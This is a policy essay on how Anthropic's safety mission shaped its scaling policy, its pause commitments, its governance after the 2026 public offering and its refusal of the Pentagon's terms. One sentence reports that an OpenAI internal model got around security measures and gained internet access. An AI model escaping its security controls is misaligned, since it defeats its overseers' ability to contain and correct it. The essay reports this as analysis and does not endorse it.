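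Anthropic had narrowed the security requirements of the same standard that month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. That may well be right, but a standard doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can change it just before having to meet it.

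### Samin's charge of unannounced changes

Anthropic has disclosed many of the changes to its scaling policy, although Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, accuses the company of weakening its commitments without saying so. It has always called the policy a living document and keeps the old versions online. Its changelog lists the narrower security standard and the dropped promise to define tests in advance.

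The history of one clause supports Samin, though. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. GovAI points out that version 2.0 greatly widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, which made the entire pause commitment depend on what competitors did.

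The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) omits the wider exception from its long list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0. According to the entry, the update maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A careful reader could have found the new wording, but comparing the texts took some effort. As of May 2026, Anthropic linked to marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the small revisions after 3.0, but not for versions 2.0 or 3.0, the two biggest rewrites.

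This also changes the order in which developers made their promises depend on competitors. OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception. If one copied the other, OpenAI probably copied Anthropic.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite.

- Dropped: the pause commitment, the detailed plans for safeguards beyond the next level, and the promise to reach, without waiting for others, a level of security that could stop thieves working for a government.
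- Kept: the level 3 safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check that Anthropic has followed its own procedures.
- Added: a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

The stricter measures that Anthropic once promised to take are now "industry-wide recommendations", which it says it will promote but can't commit to following unilaterally.

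One of the dropped rules was becoming difficult to satisfy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached that threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which served part of the same purpose.

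### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic's central reason for giving up the promise is a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

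Anthropic gives three other reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be vague. Claude passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that a better model is out before they finish.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to make governments act.
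- Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND judges that no one can yet reliably stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They worry that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A report concluding that the risk is too high won't cause as much alarm as an actual pause. They also think that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

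Williams and Freund defend dropping the promise by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception whenever the promise became awkward. The exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise nobody will honour. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

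That defence of the rewrite is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's mission is strong. If the promise was never going to hold, Anthropic got credit for more than two years for a safeguard that didn't exist.

### A model of racing developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0, where its AI is certain to cause a disaster, and 1, where it is certain not to. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

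A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, as long as s is at most Δ / e. The leader wants to avoid disaster, so it sets s as high as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

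| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of avoiding disaster if e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If perfect safety would take 20 months of work, an advantage of 0.1 is a two-month lead. When e is 0.5, the leader spends four months on safety and the runner-up spends two, so they finish almost together. The leader can spend longer on safety than its two-month lead because the runner-up also prefers not to gamble.

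The percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they are not forecasts. The useful results are that a smaller lead means less safety and that more enmity makes this worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that can see its rivals has more reason to cut its safety to match them.

A safety mission could push e in either direction. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, which suggests an e near zero. But founders who think their rivals are careless or otherwise dangerous have a high e. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model, someone who sincerely believes this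 takes more risks when the race is close. So a mission can make a company care more about safety but less willing to slow down.

### Four retreats from pause commitments

Anthropic's current policy follows the logic of the model quite closely. It makes three promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. Two of these promises apply to AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

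- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. The promise lasts only while Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

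None of these promises covers a close race in which some developers are careless, the case that matters most in the model. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which Axios quotes them describing as "moving the goalposts". Anthropic did so despite its safety mission. OpenAI had a partial safety mission, and the other two had none. Since companies with such different origins all loosened the same kind of promise within about two years, a shared pressure explains the change better than their founding does.

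The safety mission might still have slowed or limited the retreat. The list of retreats doesn't show how much each company gave up, and Anthropic at least still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead.

These four companies are also the top four in the 2026 index, but that doesn't show that better developers break their word more often, since a company can weaken only a promise it has made. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made one. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set, but neither has published any limits. Publishing none is arguably worse than publishing some and loosening them later, but it doesn't count as weakening a promise.

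Of the five developers in the index with a framework, only xAI isn't on the reviewers' list. It is also the furthest behind the leaders, which fits the idea that the pressure is strongest at the front. One exception in five is too little evidence for a conclusion, especially since xAI's limits were never strict.

Being near the front of the race can also improve safety practice, because a leading company earns more and can pay for safety teams that don't hold up its other work. The model leaves this out, since in it all safety work slows a developer down. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system in 2026 to search for ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons. It compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to do the same, and judged that it had met its goal of matching them almost three months early. A company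 short of money and computing power would have struggled to do this. Being near the front may therefore raise a developer's grades for testing while making it less willing to promise a pause, which is roughly what we see in the top four.

### The delay of November 2026

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research came up again in autumn 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic crosses it if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation makes overall progress about twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on July 8. The July version excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and progress stays steady.

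Outsiders soon disagreed with Anthropic about whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) added that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report imply that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed.

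On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It did so in an amendment to the prospectus for its public offering, and Zinner could find no separate announcement. That is an odd place for such news, and it fits Samin's complaint. But Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence before making the declaration. It had argued for version 3.0 partly on the grounds that a company has a reason not to admit crossing a threshold if the admission forces it to stop. Under the new policy the consequences are milder: more security research, detailed logs of all important AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and outside review of the results. Anthropic's decision to make the admission on the basis of a forecast is consistent with that argument.

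Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei also wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay used up about half of it.

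Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and this contrast is the best evidence from this part of Anthropic's history that its mission made a difference.

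But the delay could have other explanations. OpenAI's delay reduced the competitive disadvantage of Anthropic's, as the model would predict, since a leader can take more care when the runner-up is also taking some. Anthropic had also just told investors that it had crossed a danger threshold, so going straight on to a bigger model would have looked bad. One reader of the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic should be able to settle the question if they are free to publish what they see.

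The delay is also evidence against a close link between written promises and conduct. Anthropic didn't pause during the 29 months when it had a pause commitment, but paused nine months after dropping it. It may not have needed to pause earlier, since it says it put the required safeguards in place in time. Still, anyone relying on the policy's text would have expected a pause while the commitment was in force rather than after it was dropped.

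### How safety frameworks spread

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so spillover could be hiding much of what its mission did.

Comparing developers' frameworks could miss much of the effect of Anthropic's mission. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34% and the median developer's at 18%. If the other developers would have written the same frameworks anyway, and Anthropic without its mission would have resembled the median developer, the mission added 16 points at Anthropic and nothing elsewhere. If nobody would have written a framework without Anthropic's mission, it added 34 points at Anthropic and 18 at the median developer. The gap is 16 points in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores which is closer to the truth.

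The publication dates offer some evidence about why other companies adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months" of its own. That's fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published in the same month as the Seoul summit. The other nine companies all published after the summit. Seven of them had promised governments at Seoul that they would, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. The summit therefore can't explain OpenAI's framework, but it could explain most of the rest.

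DeepSeek and Alibaba could read Anthropic's policy, but they didn't sign the Seoul commitments and neither has published a framework, so Anthropic's example evidently wasn't enough by itself. Signing wasn't enough either, since Mistral and Z.ai signed but haven't published a framework either. Chinese developers also answer to regulators who ask for different things, so home country may explain part of this.

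But Seoul and Anthropic aren't fully separate causes. The summit asked companies for danger thresholds, matching safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards fell short, which was much the same as what Anthropic had published eight months earlier. GovAI believes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The underlying idea came from METR, though, and governments might have taken it up directly from METR. My best guess is that Seoul deserves most of the credit for when the later frameworks appeared, and METR and Anthropic deserve most of the credit for their content.

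A newer example began in September 2026, when Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and called on governments to require this of other developers. By the end of November, according to Amodei, a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If other developers now let evaluators in, Anthropic's lead on this practice will shrink because others followed its example.

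Amodei says that responsible practices also spread through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a clear case of a mission influencing rivals through recruits, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

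Mowshowitz's bigger objection is that Anthropic spreads good practice but also pushes other developers to hurry by building ever more capable models. He also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

The disagreement over whether Anthropic should stay in the race depends on how its departure would affect other developers. In a hypothetical example, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives things an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives an overall chance of about 67%, compared with 60% if it drops out and nothing else changes. But dropping out would be safer if it let the others slow down and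 that raised their chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 points.

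## Who funds and controls the developers

Frontier models cost so much to build that the people who pay for them might shape a developer's safety practice more than its founders do. Anthropic is the best company to test this on because its investors have changed a great deal while its mission has stayed much the same, and because it had to describe the investors' rights in the prospectus for its public offering in November 2026.

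### From safety donors to chip suppliers

Three of Anthropic's early investors also funded work on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led the $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another large donor to such research, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to AI safety projects, led the $580 million round in 2022.

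So many of the field's few big donors probably wouldn't have backed the same small company if its founders hadn't talked about safety, so here the mission attracted the investors. Investors can also shape a company after they arrive. Dates help to distinguish the two effects. A company's conduct should change after new investors come in if they are shaping it, while investors attracted by a mission should differ from other companies' investors from the start.

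Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. This is a reason to treat the ranking cautiously, although two of the institute's leaders signed the statement against Anthropic.

Like Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had such backers. Tallinn and Musk were early investors in DeepMind, and Moskovitz's main philanthropic organisation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The top three developers in the index therefore all had early money from people who worried about AI. But Musk also funded xAI, which came seventh, so money from a worried investor doesn't guarantee a high ranking.

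The investors a mission attracts don't always stay. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to buyers who didn't need to care about safety. By then Google and Amazon had become Anthropic's main backers. In September 2023 Anthropic had published a scaling policy in which it promised to stop training under some conditions. Amazon announced its first investment, of up to $4 billion, six days later, so it either didn't mind the promise or didn't expect it to matter.

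Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Google held about 14% of Anthropic, close to its contractual limit of 15%, and had committed to invest up to $40 billion more. Three-quarters of the new money depended on milestones. Anthropic's public offering that November raised $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The two early rounds raised less than 1% of that total. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News (2026).

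### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

If investors controlled Anthropic in the ordinary way, this change of owners should have put the mission at risk. But most of the new money came with few votes or none. The company has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
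| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Neither company can vote its shares on general matters. Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

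The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each had about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those shares are worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price, and together the seven founders' shares make up 9% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company, or $4 billion each, but they would still have 50.1% of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

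The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats, so the founders can't choose a majority of the directors, but the trust can. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

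The trust may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before the prospectus came out that the trust could also block important decisions, under rules Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Outsiders who can't read those rules can't tell how strong the trust would be in a conflict.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave, even though they had no formal power over it. Anthropic has given its employees some formal power. Whether that protects the mission depends on what they want, and many of them own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the trust itself looks like a body for good governance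 and not for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this, since they are respected people from economics, physics, global health and national security, and none is known mainly for research on controlling AI.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. The trust's directors became a majority of the board only in April, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. One of them resigned in May, and the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in October. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

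Neither the trust's board majority nor the founders' special share can explain Anthropic's grades. The company came first in the safety index in July and December 2025, when the trust's directors were still a minority, and the special share came after the index's latest edition. Before the offering, investors also elected a director of their own, Yasmin Razavi. Although the new structure didn't create Anthropic's practices, it may help preserve them.

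### What Anthropic tells investors about giving up profit

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its unusual structure may lead to decisions that hurt its finances and lower the value of its shares, a warning quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan. As an example, the company cites its decision not to build image and video generators, though they would sell, "in order to direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities".

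The general warning is weak evidence of a willingness to give up profit. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Still, the warning makes it harder for a shareholder who objects to an expensive safety decision to claim they weren't told it was possible.

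Anthropic's decision not to offer an image generator is better evidence, because the company did give up a product that its rivals sell. Safety may have been only part of the reason. Anthropic was short of computing power and sold mainly to businesses, which have more use for coding tools than for videos, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. The decision did prevent the kind of harm that reviewers criticised most in xAI's image generator.

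Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus, because it wants to sound like a normal business. If so, the prospectus understates the mission's effect. But the prospectus may instead be accurate, and Anthropic's grander statements elsewhere exaggerated. Misleading investors is illegal, which gives some reason to trust the prospectus.

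As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report periodically on how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Outsiders have little else to judge this by. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that what the company has published describes effort rather than results. Such reports can't show how often Anthropic put its purpose ahead of profit when the two conflicted.

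### Owners at the other developers

Anthropic's founders have a larger share of the votes than of the equity, which isn't unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Several of Anthropic's rivals also have owners whom ordinary investors can't remove.

| Developer | Who has the final say | Main source of money | Score, July 2026 |
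|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the seven founders | Customers and investors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation | Customers and investors | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Google's profits, mostly from advertising | 2.01 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Advertising | 1.32 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX and investors | 0.65 |
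| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | The hedge fund High-Flyer, which Liang also founded | 0.47 |

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each answer to one or two founders, and none had safety as its main stated purpose. Their scores average 1.11. The other developers with no clear claim to a safety founding, plus OpenAI, average 1.09. Protection from shareholders evidently doesn't improve a company's grade by itself. It leaves the people in charge free to follow their own priorities, so its effect depends on those priorities.

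DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer free from investor pressure. Its parent company funded it, and it had no venture capitalists demanding quick returns. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek could have used some of that freedom to do safety testing, but it published no safety framework and got a failing grade. Chinese law requires little work on catastrophic risk, which may explain part of this. Even so, if outside investors were the main reason developers neglect safety, DeepSeek should have done better than venture-funded companies such as Anthropic.

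Shareholders can also push a company to be more careful. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Ya Libnan notes that Meta had for years resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg could ignore them because he controls the vote. Anthropic's founders now have much the same ability to ignore shareholders, including any who think the company is being reckless.

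Google DeepMind came third even though it has an ordinary parent company and failed to get an independent structure from Google, so a developer doesn't need such a structure to do relatively well. Alphabet's profits probably help, because DeepMind can fund large testing teams without having to impress new investors. But Meta has the same advantage and scored 0.69 points less, so money alone doesn't explain DeepMind's grade. The worries of DeepMind's founders might help explain it, as might the habits Google developed over two decades of dealing with regulators.

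Google's stake in Anthropic could make their race slightly safer. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a runner-up takes fewer risks if it gains something when the leader wins. If Google cares only about money and would otherwise get nothing from Anthropic's success, its 13.4% stake reduces enmity (how much a team minds its rival winning) from 1 to about 0.87. If Anthropic leads by 0.25, the chance of avoiding disaster then rises from 25% to 29%. The exact numbers matter less than the direction of the effect, which is small because Google would still much prefer to win.

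### Do capital needs leave only profit-maximisers?

Some writers on AI policy think that differences between owners hardly matter, because the cost of computing power forces every leading developer to maximise profit. On this view, only giant technology companies and very large investors can pay for frontier models, and they have to justify the expense to their own shareholders. They won't spend billions on a model that its makers might refuse to release if they could back a less cautious rival. A developer willing to give up profit therefore loses its funding and falls behind, so charters and trusts don't last once they become expensive.

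OpenAI's history supports the argument. Microsoft helped defeat the board in 2023 by offering jobs to Altman and his staff, and investors later made part of their funding conditional on OpenAI adopting a new legal structure.

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with legal rights to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it, but Unilever found a way around those rights once they became expensive. The board tried to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever overrode it in 2022 and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, as Fortune (2026) recounts in an article on AI companies. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

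Anthropic has no owner like Unilever, and the shares its suppliers hold carry no votes. The suppliers' power comes from their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at that rate. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year, which is slightly more than a year's revenue. PitchBook (2026) adds that Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties, so losing the support of either would hurt both its supply and its revenue. On these terms, Anthropic would find it very hard to afford a long voluntary pause.

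Zinner says the existence of these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the offering and private sale added about $117 billion after costs. That would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over without any revenue. This would be a good time for Anthropic to make an expensive decision for safety, and it announced its six-week delay in pretraining ten days after the offering closed.

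Anthropic's share offering counts against the claim that investors won't fund a company that might put safety first. Anthropic told investors that it might, gave them almost no power to stop it, and still sold its shares above the expected price range. However, the buyers may not have believed the warning. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told them that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic's own scaling policy treats automated AI research as a danger and sets a threshold for it. Investors could reasonably conclude that the company will pursue it anyway.

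The retreats from pause commitments are a better test of investors' influence. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. But Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs too, and both could pay for their models out of advertising profits, so dependence on outside investors can't be the common cause. Competition could be, since it threatens a company's profits whether or not the company needs to raise money.

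Investors had given Safe Superintelligence about $3 billion by April 2025, although the company had promised to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. So some investors will fund a company that puts off profit for years. But Anthropic has to pay its suppliers that much every two weeks or so, and there is no sign yet that anyone will fund such a company on Anthropic's scale.

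I think the strong version of the argument, that every leading developer maximises profit, is wrong or at least not very useful, because it can't explain why Anthropic scores twice as high as Meta. The record fits a weaker version much better, in which developers have some freedom in how carefully they work, but none has yet kept a promise that would have meant losing its place at the frontier. The mission could matter a great deal within that limit.

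### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's caution might also be its most profitable choice, given its customers. Corporate customers take on some of a model's risks, so they might pay more for a supplier with published tests and clear rules about who is responsible. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on corporate customers. If these customers reward safety, a company with the same customers but no safety mission would behave in much the same way.

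Other companies that sell to businesses provide a rough check. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs ranked highest in the 2025 transparency index, so corporate customers may well reward openness about data and models. But Cohere also sells to businesses, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI rated. Buyers apparently don't insist on a good plan for preventing catastrophes. This makes sense, because a bank benefits directly when a model handles its data well, while stopping a bioweapon benefits everyone, whether or not they are customers.

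The order of events also makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. Anthropic's founders stated their mission in 2021, two years before they released Claude to the public. A company planning ahead for cautious customers would have been more likely to promise reliability and privacy than to warn that its technology could be catastrophic.

Commercial motives could still explain much of what Anthropic has done since. To separate them from the mission, a researcher would want to see several things:

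- Sales records showing how often customers asked about safety, and whether the answers won or lost contracts.
- Safety work on models that a company uses only internally, which customers never see.
- What happens when a developer's customers change. If OpenAI's practice moved closer to Anthropic's as it sold more to businesses, that would favour the commercial explanation.
- Decisions in which the cautious choice clearly loses money.

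The evidence on internal models is mixed. Anthropic has promised to cover some of them in its risk reports, something few customers would think to ask for. But its lead over OpenAI in the index disappears in the existential safety domain, where customers have the least to gain and a safety mission should matter most.

Founders who talk about safety may also attract cautious customers, whose money then pays for more safety work. Those customers would mediate the mission's effect. Safety practices that bring in revenue wouldn't need a trust to protect them from investors. But revenue would protect only the practices that customers value, and customers can also penalize a developer for being cautious. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could lead some customers to delay purchases or not buy at all, Nolan reports.

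## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms: tracing how a mission could act

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. The lawsuits that followed made private emails, contract terms and sworn statements public, so we can follow this decision step by step and look for the mission's effect, which isn't possible with scores.

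### How a mission could affect a decision

A statement from 2021 can change what a company does in 2026 only through people, rules or habits that still exist. This could happen in at least five ways, and each should leave evidence.

The most obvious way a mission could act is through a company's staff. If a mission attracts people who care about safety, researchers should move to the company from its rivals, and some should protest or leave when it breaks a promise. Jan Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, though OpenAI has since hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic. There is less evidence of protest. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that there is concern "within our organization" about catastrophic risks from AI, but this is a general worry, not an objection to a particular decision.

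A mission can also shape a company's research. If it does, we would expect the company to spend money on problems whose solutions wouldn't help sales, and to use what it learns when deciding what to allow. Comparable figures for safety staff are hard to get, but Anthropic published more than twice as many safety papers in 2025 as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Founders who still run a company have the authority to act on their mission directly. If a mission works through this authority, we would expect the founders to make the costly decisions themselves and nobody to be able to reverse those decisions. OpenAI's board lacked such authority in 2023, when staff and investors forced it to take Sam Altman back.

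The effect of legal duties is harder to observe. If Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation affects its decisions, board minutes should show it, but those are private. The status may matter more as protection, because shareholders have a harder time complaining about a contract the company gave up.

Finally, a company that has talked about safety for years has a reputation to lose, so its executives should worry about how recruits and customers would react if it broke its commitments. Executives who cared only about the brand would have the same worry, which makes a company's private actions better evidence of a mission than its public ones.

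### From the first contracts to the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. By January 2026 the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

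| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agrees to drop most of them but keeps the two prohibitions. |
| December 4, 2025 | Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, begin three months of emails and draft contracts. |
| January 9, 2026 | Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. |
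| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses. |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces that he will label the company a supply-chain risk and bans military contractors from doing any business with it. |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the formal designation. The same morning, Michael emails Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." |
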